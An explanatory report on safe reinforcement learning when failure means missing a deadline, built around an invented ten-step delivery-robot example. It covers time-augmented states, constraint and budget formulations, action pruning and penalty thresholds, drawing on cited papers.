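# Safe reinforcement learning when failure means missing a time limit

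## What does it mean for an agent to fail by running out of time?

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning is also concerned with how often the program fails. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise reward in problems where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Most work in the area treats failure as a bad event at a recognisable moment, such as a robot hitting a person or a walking machine falling over. But a robot can also fail by not reaching its destination before a deadline, even if it never hits anything or falls over.

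### The basic vocabulary

The agent is the learning program, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the current situation, or state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one run, from a starting state until something ends it.

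The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards discounted. In the notation of Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, the return from step $t$ onwards is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that comes 100 steps later counts for about 37% of its face value. If the episode has a fixed time limit $T$, the sum stops at $R_T$, and because it is finite the agent can do without discounting altogether ($\gamma = 1$).

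A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. Many algorithms learn an estimate of this function by bootstrapping, which means using one estimate to improve another. Suppose the agent leaves state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$. It then moves its estimate for $s$ towards $r + \gamma v(s')$, the reward plus the discounted estimate for $s'$. If the episode has truly ended, there are no further rewards, so the target is just $r$. Most of the technical difficulty with time limits comes from deciding which of these two targets to use when the agent runs out of time.

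A return-maximising agent is trained only to raise expected return. García and Fernández call this objective risk-neutral because it does not account for how much the return varies between episodes. A safe agent is one whose training or execution also limits how often it fails.

### Crashes and timeouts

A timeout failure is an episode that reaches its time limit $T$ before the agent reaches the goal. Whether it has occurred depends on every step up to $T$, whereas a state-based failure, such as a crash, requires only one bad state. For example, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated navigation tasks, assigns a cost whenever the agent's robot runs into clutter, which a contact sensor could detect.

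Timeouts are hard to tie to a location. A robot running late may be in a stretch of corridor at step 10 that a robot on schedule crosses at step 4, so there is no region of the map to mark as unsafe. It is also hard to identify which actions caused a timeout, since the robot may have lost the time in one detour at the start or in brief hesitations at every corner.

Avoiding crashes can also conflict with avoiding timeouts. Roboticists speak of the freezing robot problem, in which a cautious planner in a dense crowd judges every path unsafe and stops. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a simulated service robot to cross a room full of walking pedestrians. An episode ended when the robot reached the goal, hit a pedestrian or a wall, or exceeded the time limit. Over 30,000 test episodes, the robot timed out in fewer than 0.5% at every crowd size, but its rate of collisions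 with pedestrians rose from 4.5% with five pedestrians to 17.4% with ten. These results show that a robot can rarely time out and still collide often. They do not isolate the effect of time pressure, because a denser crowd would probably raise collisions under most policies.

A timeout rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the time limit. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) counts a timeout when the robot has not arrived within 50 seconds. *HiCrowd* (2026) allows three times the straight-line travel time, and separately records the share of time steps at which the robot is stationary. Doubling either limit could turn some failures into successes without any change in the robot's behaviour.

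Researchers also disagree on how bad a timeout is. Malmir and colleagues subtract 50 points for a timeout, the same as for a collision. *OASIS* (Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues, 2026), which also studies robot navigation, gives the agent a small penalty for every step and a separate one for collisions or leaving the permitted area, but its reward has no term for the timeout itself.

### Real deadlines and training cut-offs

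Time limits serve two purposes, and Pardo and colleagues gave the standard account of why the distinction matters. Some limits are part of the task, such as a noon deadline for delivering a parcel. Others exist only for convenience in training, because resetting the environment every few hundred steps exposes the agent to more varied situations and stops it from wandering in circles.

Under a real deadline, the right action depends on the time left, so an agent that cannot observe the time left cannot choose it. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state toy problem. The agent starts in the first state, where staying gives no reward. Jumping to the second gives a reward of 1, but the agent cannot go back, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to wait until the final step and then jump. An agent that does not know the time left cannot tell which step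 is the last, so the best it can do is never jump.

Their Queue of Cars problem is closer to a safety problem. A car stuck in a slow queue must reach an exit nine slots ahead before time runs out. Staying in the queue advances it one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking advances it with probability 0.8 but carries a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit and the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts leave it where it was. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and queueing 50%, so overtaking is better. With two steps left, the car does best to queue first and overtake only if that fails, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking at once and trying again if necessary gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The best action in the same position therefore depends on the time left, and the deadline makes the dangerous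 action worthwhile.

Hiding the clock also distorts what the agent learns. In another of their examples, a small grid with two goals and only three steps per episode, an agent that cannot see the time remaining heads for the nearest goal even when it cannot get there in time. During training it sometimes left a given square with enough time to reach the goal and sometimes without, so its value estimate for that square mixes the two cases.

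The remedy is a time-augmented state, which combines the ordinary state with the number of steps used or left. *About Time* (2025) develops a formal language for rewards that depend on delays and deadlines, and its simplest version adds whole-number clock readings to the state. A timeout can then be identified from a single state, one with no steps left and the goal not reached. Pardo and colleagues concede that agents without a clock often perform tolerably, for instance when the limit is so long that they rarely reach it, or when something they can observe, such as distance travelled, serves as a rough clock.

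When training cuts an episode off, by contrast, the agent should keep bootstrapping from the last state it saw, because the task would otherwise have continued. If it uses the target for a true ending instead, it learns to assign low values to good states that happened to come last. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) met this problem in *Bridging the Gap* when training legged robots to walk at a commanded speed, a task with no natural end. Their algorithm stores past experience and reuses it many times. They changed it to keep the final observation before each reset, along with a flag for timeouts, so that it can still estimate future reward beyond the cut-off. Together with several other changes, this allowed the algorithm to match the performance of its main rival.

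In experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent's behavior depended on how Pardo and colleagues treated the time limit. When they treated a 300-step limit as part of the task and let the agent observe the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall, which gained a little extra distance. The agent learned to hop for at least a million steps when they treated a 200-step limit only as a cut-off.

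Before version 0.26, Gym, a widely used library of training environments and the predecessor of Gymnasium, gave a single signal, "done", for every kind of ending. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that the library's maintainers split it into "terminated" for a real ending and "truncated" for an outside cut-off because people often confused the two. In July 2022, the maintainers had checked the top four search results for tutorials on one popular algorithm, and only one handled the difference correctly. Under the rules in Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a deadline inherent to the task counts as a termination, and the agent's observation must then include the time remaining.

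Because of the correction, good practice now treats a time limit as a cut-off unless someone has declared otherwise, and safe reinforcement learning has adopted this default. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, bootstraps through time limits in its experiments and describes this as standard practice. With a real deadline that would be a mistake, because a robot three steps short of its destination when time expired would get credit for an arrival that came too late. Some work mixes the two treatments. Malmir and colleagues penalise a timeout as a failure, but their algorithm bootstraps past it, and the 127 numbers their policy observes do not include the time left.

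The same choice comes up in training language models, where the limit is usually the length of an answer. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that at first punished answers cut off at the limit. This penalized sound reasoning merely for being long, and leaving those answers out of the training signal made learning more stable. In the experiments of *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), however, the benefit of leaving them out shrank as the limit grew, and at 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the model did better when overlong answers counted against it. *Timely Machine* (2026) instead tells the model how many seconds it has and gives no reward once they have passed.

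### A delivery robot with ten steps

From here on, this report uses a small invented example. A delivery robot fails if it does not reach its destination within 10 steps. It can take one of two routes.

| Route | Steps needed | Return | Chance of missing the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | always 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Bonus | 9 with probability 0.8, 13 with probability 0.2 | 10, on time or not | 0.2 |

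The robot cannot tell in advance whether the bonus route will take 9 steps or 13. There is no discounting, and the only failure is a timeout. A return-maximising agent with no penalty for lateness compares returns of 10 and 7, takes the bonus route and misses one deadline in five. The average length of that route, 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 13 = 9.8 steps, is within the limit, so checking only the average would not reveal these failures.

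A clock would not help the robot. It chooses its route at the start, when the clock always shows ten steps left, so it already has all the information it could have. It fails because its return does not depend on being on time. The agents without clocks in the examples above, by contrast, failed at what they were rewarded for doing.

*OSCAR* (2026) studies a robot that finds its path blocked and must decide whether to wait or take another route, without knowing how long the obstacle will remain. In its simulations, an episode fails if the robot has not arrived within 3,600 seconds.

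### Failing while learning, and four ways to fail less

Training failures are those that happen while the agent is still learning, and there can be many of them even if the finished policy never fails. Suppose the delivery robot takes the bonus route 500 times before it learns to always take the direct one. The finished policy is never late, but about 100 customers have already received a late parcel. These failures are harmless in a simulator, but with a real robot they may be most of the harm. This is why OpenAI built Safety Gym to measure mistakes during training and proposed the average cost over all of training as one basis for comparing algorithms.

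Four main tools make an agent fail less often. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the return each time the agent fails, for example whenever a parcel is late. A constraint limits how often the agent may fail, say to one delivery in twenty, and the algorithm maximises return within that limit. It usually does this by solving a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which caps expected total cost. A safety regulariser is a term in the training objective, or a second policy, that pulls the learned policy towards behaviour considered safe, such as taking the direct route. A fallback policy is a separate policy, trusted to avoid failure, that takes over when the learned policy looks unsafe.

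## Why is a time limit hard to write as a constraint?

The rule that a delivery robot should be late at most once in twenty deliveries is easy to state but harder to give to a learning algorithm as a constraint. The standard framework adds up costs from single steps, and a robot can miss a deadline even when no single step caused the delay.

The framework is the CMDP, in which every step carries a cost as well as a reward. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, write the problem as

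$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} C(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the episodes it produces, $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the cost and $d$ is the limit on expected total cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the same formulation. Many algorithms enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on the cost. Low and Kumar point out that $C$ depends only on the current state and action, and that someone has to supply its numerical values.

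A crash fits this form well. The designer can assign a cost of 1 to every step the robot spends in contact with an obstacle. This counts steps rather than crashes, but it errs on the side of caution, because the expected number of steps in a hazardous region is at least the probability of entering it (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018, *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*). A policy that keeps the expected count below 0.05 therefore enters the region in fewer than 5% of episodes.

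The obvious way to write a deadline as a constraint, counting 1 for every step before arrival and setting the limit $d$ to 10, limits only the average journey time. The bonus route satisfies it with an average of 9.8 steps. Lowering the limit to 9 helps, but the robot could still take the bonus route on five journeys in nine and the 8-step direct route on the rest, making 11% of its deliveries late. A limit of 8.45 would reduce lateness to 5%, but to calculate that limit, the designer would already need to know each route's possible journey times and how often each occurs.

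### Safety and liveness

Program verification, the branch of computer science that proves whether software meets its specification, distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave it a general formal treatment in 1985. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. If a run violates it, the violation is certain by some particular step, and nothing that follows can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite number of steps can prove that a run violates it, because the good event might still come later.

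"The robot eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, because however long the robot has wandered, it might still arrive. Despite the similar wording, "the robot reaches its destination within $T$ steps" is formally a safety property, because a history of $T$ steps without an arrival refutes it. Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021), in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction between specification languages. Linear temporal logic, a common notation for describing behaviour over time, can express "eventually visit region A", but they use languages with explicit time bounds for "eventually visit region A in 10 minutes".

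Software can check a time-bounded property with a finite automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and ends in an accepting or rejecting state. *Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows* (Lin, Koochakzadeh and colleagues, 2023) builds automata with a "trash" state, which a run enters when it violates the requirement. Adding time to the state turns a missed deadline into a bad state in the same way.

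The formal sense of "safety" differs from the usual one in robotics. Stopping may prevent a collision, but a robot with a deadline cannot stay safe by waiting. Lin and colleagues use "safety" to mean avoiding undesirable states or actions, so they describe requirements like theirs as "beyond safety".

### Adding a clock and a flag

Let $G$ be the set of goal states. To the ordinary state $s_t$ and the clock $k_t = t$ of the time-augmented state, the encoding adds a flag $g_t$, which is 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 from then on:

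$$g_0 = \mathbf{1}\{s_0 \in G\}, \qquad g_{t+1} = \max\big(g_t,\ \mathbf{1}\{s_{t+1} \in G\}\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The clock and the flag update from their previous values and the new position, so the agent needs no other memory of the past. The cost is then

$$C(s_t,k_t,g_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k_t = T \text{ and } g_t = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

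Only the last term of the sum can differ from zero, so the total cost of an episode is 1 if the agent missed the deadline and 0 if it did not. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} C(s_t,k_t,g_t)\right] = \Pr(g_T = 0) = \Pr(\text{timeout failure})$$

Setting $d = 0.05$ now allows at most one late delivery in twenty, as the designer intended. If the episode ends on arrival, the clock is enough without the flag, because the agent's position at step $T$ shows whether it has arrived. The flag is needed when the agent can reach the goal and then keep collecting rewards elsewhere.

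The encoding adapts Chow and colleagues' construction for hazards. They add a yes-or-no variable that records whether the agent has ever entered a hazardous region, and use it to assign a cost only to the first entry. Expected total cost then equals the probability of ever entering. Their version needs no clock, because the violation happens at the moment of entry. Their theory includes a time-out only as an assumption that guarantees every episode ends.

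### What remains difficult

The clock multiplies the number of states. A five-by-five grid has 25 positions, and with a limit of 10 steps the clock has 11 readings, which makes 275 position-time pairs. The flag can double that to 550. In one of Aksaray and colleagues' test problems, 154 combinations of position and task progress became 9,548 states with an episode of 62 steps and 18,788 with an episode of 122. A neural network does not need a table this large because it can take the clock as one more input, but it still has to learn how the best action changes as time runs out.

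The set of bad positions also changes with the time left. Suppose the goal is in a corner of the five-by-five grid and the robot moves one cell at a time, horizontally or vertically. With eight steps left, it can reach the goal from anywhere. With five steps left, six of the 25 positions are too far away, and with three left, 15 are. Methods that keep an agent out of a fixed region cannot represent this unless the region is defined by time as well as position. Failure also often becomes unavoidable before the deadline, as when the robot is four cells away with three steps left.

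The learning algorithm receives no cost until the episode ends. If a policy misses 5% of its deadlines, one step in 200 has a cost when episodes last 10 steps, and one in 6,000 when they last 300. The mistake that caused a miss may have been the choice of route at step 0, so the algorithm has to carry the information back through every step in between. One way to give it an earlier signal is to train a safety critic on the time-augmented state, so that the critic's estimate of future failure rises as soon as the robot falls behind.

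Some shortcuts for ordinary costs fail when the cost is a missed deadline. Chow and colleagues review one that divides the limit evenly among the steps, so that a limit of 5% over 10 steps allows an expected cost of 0.5% at each. Every action passes this test until the final move, because no earlier step can incur a cost. At the final move, a robot two cells from the goal has no action that passes.

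Chow and colleagues' own method spreads the limit more flexibly by assigning each state an upper bound on the cost still to come. It permits only policies under which the current cost plus the expected bound at the next state does not exceed the current state's bound. Applied to the clock-and-flag cost, these bounds would limit the chance of missing the deadline for each position and amount of time left. However, the method starts from a policy that already meets the limit, and they tested it on grids with obstacles, where failure was state-based.

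Discounting can make the constraint almost meaningless. Many algorithms discount costs as well as rewards, so a cost of 1 at step $T$ counts as $\gamma^T$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 10$, a 5% limit on missed deadlines permits 5.5%. With $T = 300$, a missed deadline counts as only 0.049, so a robot that never arrives satisfies the same limit. The designer can avoid this by leaving the cost undiscounted or by multiplying it by $\gamma^{-T}$.

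Finally, some starting positions are too far from the destination for any policy to arrive on time. If 10% of deliveries start from such positions, no policy can meet a 5% limit on late deliveries. If 3% do, the robot can miss only about 2% of the remaining deliveries and still meet the limit. In the first case, an algorithm that keeps adjusting the policy to meet the limit will never succeed, and this may not be obvious from the training data.

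### A limit on the average permits mixing

Even a correctly encoded constraint limits only the average rate of lateness over episodes. If the delivery robot takes the bonus route with probability $q$, it is late at a rate of $0.2q$ and its expected return is $7 + 3q$. A limit of 5% allows $q = 0.25$, for a return of 7.75. Always taking the direct route earns only 7, and always taking the bonus route breaks the limit, so the robot does best by choosing between them at random. This is normal for a CMDP. The classical theory that Chow and colleagues rely on guarantees that an optimal policy exists among those that may choose actions at random.

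A customer whose parcel goes by the bonus route still faces a 20% chance of a late delivery. Late deliveries could also be concentrated in one district. If a quarter of all parcels go there and the robot always uses the bonus route for them, only 5% of parcels overall would be late, but 20% of that district's parcels would be. A designer who finds this unacceptable needs a limit that applies to each episode or each starting point.

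### Treating time as a budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, require the agent to stay within its cost limit with probability one. They give the example of landing an aircraft, where a 99% chance of success may not be enough. Their method treats the limit $d$ as a budget, subtracts the cost of each step and adds the remainder to the state. If $l$ is the cost of a step and $\gamma_l$ is its discount factor, the remaining budget $z$ follows

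$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_l}$$

Once $z$ falls below zero, it stays negative because costs are never negative. From then on, the agent incurs a large fixed cost $n$ at each step instead of its ordinary task cost. Sootla and colleagues prove that as $n$ grows, the optimal values approach those of a problem in which exceeding the budget has infinite cost. They implement the change as a wrapper around the environment, so it works with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

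Sootla and colleagues' equations suit a deadline well, although this application is an inference. If every step before arrival carries a charge of 1, the budget is 10 and there is no discount, the remaining budget is the number of steps left. The same per-step charge failed earlier as a limit on average journey time, but it works here because the budget applies to each journey separately. With a discount of $\gamma_l = 0.99$, the charges for ten steps total 9.56, so a budget of 9.56 rules out the same journeys. Sootla and colleagues also report that a policy trained with one budget can work with others, which suggests that one policy might serve several deadlines.

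The disadvantage is that guaranteeing on-time arrival may reduce return or be impossible. The delivery robot would have to take the direct route every time and give up the extra 0.75 of return it could get if it were allowed to be late 5% of the time. If any move can go wrong, as in most realistic environments, there may be no policy that always arrives in time. A finite $n$ then acts as a penalty, and the rate of lateness depends on how large the designer makes $n$.

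### Removing actions that leave too little time

Aksaray and colleagues aim for a chosen probability of success in every training episode. The designer writes the task in time window temporal logic, a language for requirements such as being at a pickup point for one step within the first 20 steps. An automaton tracks progress, and the algorithm combines that progress with the agent's position and a clock.

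The agent does not need to know the exact probability of each outcome. It needs to know which states each action can lead to, and which of those outcomes have a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The simplest version of the method also assumes that no move can set the agent back by more than one step. Suppose the agent has $k$ steps left and needs $D$ more to finish. A move that goes wrong costs it two steps, one for the move itself and one to make up the lost ground, so it can afford $\lfloor (k-D)/2 \rfloor$ such moves, rounding down. If it heads straight for completion, its chance of finishing in time is at least

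$$\sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor (k-D)/2 \rfloor} \binom{k}{i}\,\varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{k-i}$$

With ten steps left, eight needed and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent can afford one bad move, and the formula gives 0.736.

Before training begins, the algorithm removes any action whose worst possible outcome would push this figure below the target. The agent then uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from each action in each state, but chooses only among the remaining actions. If none remain, it moves directly towards completing the task. Aksaray and colleagues prove that the agent succeeds with at least the target probability from the first episode onwards, provided that the formula meets the target at every possible start. This guarantee applies to a relaxed version of the task, in which intermediate time windows may be extended if the whole task still fits within the episode.

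In a test of the method, a simulated drone on an eight-by-eight grid had to collect a package, deliver it to one of two sites and return to base, with 20 steps for each stage and 62 in all. It also earned rewards for flying over areas worth monitoring. Each move went as intended with probability 0.9. With a target of 70%, the drone completed the task in 85.3% of 400,000 training episodes. Ordinary Q-learning, with a reward only for completing the task, eventually learned to do so but succeeded in only 35.8% of the same number of episodes. The drone therefore ran out of time in about 59,000 episodes with the method and 257,000 with Q-learning. Part of the difference comes from prior knowledge, because the method had information about which outcomes were likely and Q-learning did not.

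The theorem's proof appears to have a gap. The algorithm lets the agent return to exploring whenever good luck puts it ahead of schedule, and each return can use up the time it has gained. Consider a robot in a long corridor, eight cells from its goal with ten steps left. A forward move slips back one cell with probability 0.1, a backward move always works, and the target success rate is 70%. The formula gives 0.736 at the start, which meets the target. If the robot's first six moves all succeed, which happens 53% of the time, it is two cells away with four steps left. The algorithm now permits a step backwards, because walking forward after that step would still succeed 73% of the time. A robot that always takes that step reaches the goal in time in only about 62% of episodes. The success rates in the drone experiment all exceeded their targets, so the problem did not show up there.

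In their follow-up, Lin and colleagues give a guarantee for the original time windows, without stretching them. They assume upper and lower limits on the probability of every transition and work backwards from the last step, where the chance of success is 1 if the agent has finished and 0 if it has not. At each earlier state, they calculate the lowest chance of success for each action within those limits and keep the highest of these values. In the basic version, an agent that runs out of permitted actions follows the most reliable policy until it finishes or fails.

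This made the agent very cautious. In a test on a six-by-six grid with 35-step episodes, it earned a reward of only about 20 per episode, whatever the target. A second version splits the episode at the intermediate deadlines and lets the agent explore again in each part. To keep the overall target at 90%, each of the four parts must succeed with probability 97.4%. Moves actually went wrong 3% of the time, and Lin and colleagues varied both the target and the rate of error that the algorithm assumed:

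| Target | Assumed rate of error | Success during training | Average reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 78.9% | 79.0 |
| 90% | 3% | 98.0% | 49.8 |
| 90% | 13% | 99.9% | 20.7 |

Raising the target reduced the agent's reward by more than a third, and overestimating the error rate cut the remaining reward by more than half. The method would also stop the delivery robot from mixing its routes. With a 95% target, it would remove the bonus route, because a robot on that route has only an 80% chance of arriving on time.

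Vignola and colleagues' algorithm requires a different kind of prior knowledge, a rough initial model of the environment that is good enough to identify at least one safe policy. The algorithm learns a model of the environment, draws a set of plausible variations on it and looks for a policy that keeps expected cost within the limit in all of them. They prove that, with high probability, the agent then respects that limit throughout training. The clock-and-flag cost fits their definition of a constraint, but their proof assumes that random noise affects every component of the state, which isn't true of a clock or a yes-or-no flag. Extending the guarantee to deadlines would therefore require a new proof.

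### Learning the constraint from examples

Sometimes a designer can recognise a bad run but cannot write down a cost for it. Low and Kumar train a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of its inputs, to classify runs as safe or unsafe. At each step, the network outputs the logarithm of a probability of safety, and the sum of these outputs determines how the whole run is classified. The method turns one label for a whole run into a cost for each step. The policy also receives the network's running summary as input, so its actions can depend on what has already happened.

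A script labelled about 400,000 runs for each task, collected from an agent trained without constraints. The network classified 97–99% of runs correctly. In simulated walking and driving tasks, the resulting agent reached the target of 90% safe runs. A version whose policy could not see the summary did worse on three of the tasks. The constraints applied to recent behaviour, such as average speed over the last 50 steps or the share of the last 20 steps spent outside a permitted zone.

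This approach would probably help less with a deadline. Low and Kumar also label shorter segments of each run, but a robot that has not arrived after nine steps out of ten has not yet broken any rule. Correct labels would therefore teach the network to put the whole cost on the last step, as the clock-and-flag encoding does. Labelling a run as unsafe from the moment the goal is out of reach would give an earlier signal, but the labeller would need to know how long the rest of the journey takes. Collecting the examples also requires an agent trained without constraints to miss many deadlines.

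## Can a penalty for missing the time limit make an agent safe?

A large enough penalty keeps the delivery robot on time. Suppose the designer subtracts $p$ points for each late delivery. The robot is late on one bonus-route journey in five, so that route is now worth $10 - 0.2p$ on average, while the direct route is still worth 7. The robot prefers the direct route when

$$10 - 0.2p < 7, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 15$$

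With a penalty of 14, the robot takes the bonus route every time and is late for 20% of its deliveries, the same as with no penalty. With a penalty of 16, it is never late.

The threshold is the extra return from the risky route divided by the extra chance of failure, here 3 / 0.2 = 15. If the bonus route ran late only 2% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 150. Ruling out a rarer delay takes a larger penalty, so the designer has to know roughly how rare the delay is or choose a very large penalty to be sure. Rewarding punctuality instead gives the same threshold. If the robot earns $r$ extra points for each delivery on time, the routes are worth $10 + 0.8r$ and $7 + r$, which are equal when $r = 15$.

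### Discounting and distant deadlines

Discounting weakens a penalty that comes late in an episode. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a penalty of 15 at step 10 counts as only $15 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 5.2$ when the robot chooses its route. If the two routes are still worth 10 and 7 at the start, the bonus route is worth about 9.0 after the penalty, and the robot takes it. The penalty would now have to exceed 43 to make the robot choose the other route. If the penalty were applied when the robot arrived late at step 13, instead of at the deadline, it would have to exceed 59.

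Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved a general result of this kind. They study systems in which every action has a certain outcome and some states count as failures. From some of the other states, the agent can avoid failure forever. From the rest, it will fail whatever it does, and the proof assumes that this takes at most $T_f$ steps. In discrete time, any penalty above

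$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

is then sufficient. Here $R_U$ is the highest reward per step available once failure is inevitable, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state from which the agent can stay safe. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for a step after which failure is inevitable, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for a step after which it is still avoidable. The bracket is an upper estimate of what the agent could gain by accepting failure, and dividing by $\gamma^{T_f}$ makes up for the delay before the penalty arrives. Above $p^*$, the optimal policy never fails if failure is avoidable, and it earns as much as any safe policy can. Larger penalties preserve both properties, so the designer can overshoot.

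The formula gives a much larger penalty when failure can take longer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst safe state is worth 0, and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is about 13 when failure follows within 10 steps and about 1,960 when it can take 300.

Massiani and colleagues do not discuss deadlines, but their setting can include one if the state contains a clock. $T_f$ then cannot exceed the time limit, though it can be nearly as long. A robot that wastes all its spare time at the start of a 300-step journey is then certain to be late, but it receives the penalty almost 300 steps later. As with a constraint, the simplest remedy is not to discount.

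Crashes usually follow much sooner after they become unavoidable. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that is too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. How far ahead the driver needs to look depends on how long the car takes to stop. They also assume certain outcomes, and that failure follows within $H^*$ steps once it is inevitable. In their version, a failed agent stays in the failure state and loses $C$ points at every step from then on. Safe actions always have higher values than unsafe ones if

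$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must exceed 0.11 per step if $H^*$ is 10 and 19.4 if it is 300.

Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm that learns a model of the environment, uses it to look 10 steps ahead and sets $C$ from the rewards it has observed. They tested it on four simulated robots, where failure meant falling over or, for one of them, touching the ground with its head. The algorithm achieved returns similar to or better than those of several model-free safe algorithms, with far fewer failures. When they fixed $C$ by hand, larger values reduced failures but slowed learning. A 10-step lookahead would help the delivery robot, which has a limit of 10 steps for its whole journey. With a 300-step limit, the lookahead would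 often reveal a delay only after the robot could no longer make up the time.

Massiani and colleagues note that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, which the proofs don't account for. With a penalty of 10,000, for instance, if a neural network's estimate of the chance of lateness were off by one percentage point, its estimate of a route's value would be off by 100 points, far more than the 3-point difference between the robot's two routes.

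### Learning the size of the penalty

Neither proof covers the delivery robot, because its bonus route is sometimes late and sometimes not. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance. They consider undiscounted tasks that end in either a safe goal or an unsafe state, and look for the mildest penalty that makes the optimal policy as safe as possible whatever the other rewards are. They call it the Minmax penalty and express it as a negative reward:

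$$\bar R_{\text{MIN}} = \min\left\{R_{\text{MIN}},\ (R_{\text{MIN}} - R_{\text{MAX}})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

$R_{\text{MIN}}$ and $R_{\text{MAX}}$ are the lowest and highest rewards per step. $D$, the diameter, is the longest expected time to finish an episode from any state under any policy that eventually finishes it. $C$ now stands for controllability, the smallest amount by which changing the policy changes the chance of ending safely.

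For the delivery robot, $C$ is 0.2, as in the threshold calculation. If its episodes stopped at the deadline, the bonus route would have the longest expected duration, $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 10 = 9.2$ steps. With rewards between 0 and 2 per step, the formula gives a penalty of 92, about six times what the robot needs, because the formula has to work for every set of rewards in that range, not just the robot's.

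In 2023, Nangue Tasse and colleagues presented the formula as the exact threshold. In an updated account of the work, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) give only lower and upper bounds, and state that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The practical method is much simpler, as Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) describe it in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference between them as the penalty.

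If the value estimates started at zero, this rule would give the delivery robot a penalty of about 10 once it had learned what the bonus route is worth, which is too small to change its choice. But each late delivery would lower the estimated value of being on the road with no time left, widening the gap and raising the penalty until it passed 15. If some deliveries were late whatever the robot did, the penalty would keep growing, because every unavoidable failure would lower the minimum again.

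The main experiment in 2023 used a Safety Gym task in which a simple robot drives to a goal among hazards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the task so that any collision ended the episode, and limited episodes to 1,000 steps. They added the learned penalty to a standard return-maximising algorithm and compared it with the unmodified algorithm and two constrained algorithms with a cost limit of zero, averaging results over 10 runs. The algorithm with the learned penalty failed far less often than the other three, which all had fairly high failure rates, but its returns were also lower.

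In the sample trajectories from this experiment, a run counts as a failure if the robot hits a hazard or takes more than 1,000 steps to reach the goal. This is close to a timeout failure, but the penalty applied only to collisions. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also discuss their failure-rate curves in terms of collisions, so the experiment provides good evidence about crashes but weak evidence about deadlines. In the original version of the task, where the robot could hit a hazard and carry on, the agent with the learned penalty was still safer than the others but struggled to earn rewards.

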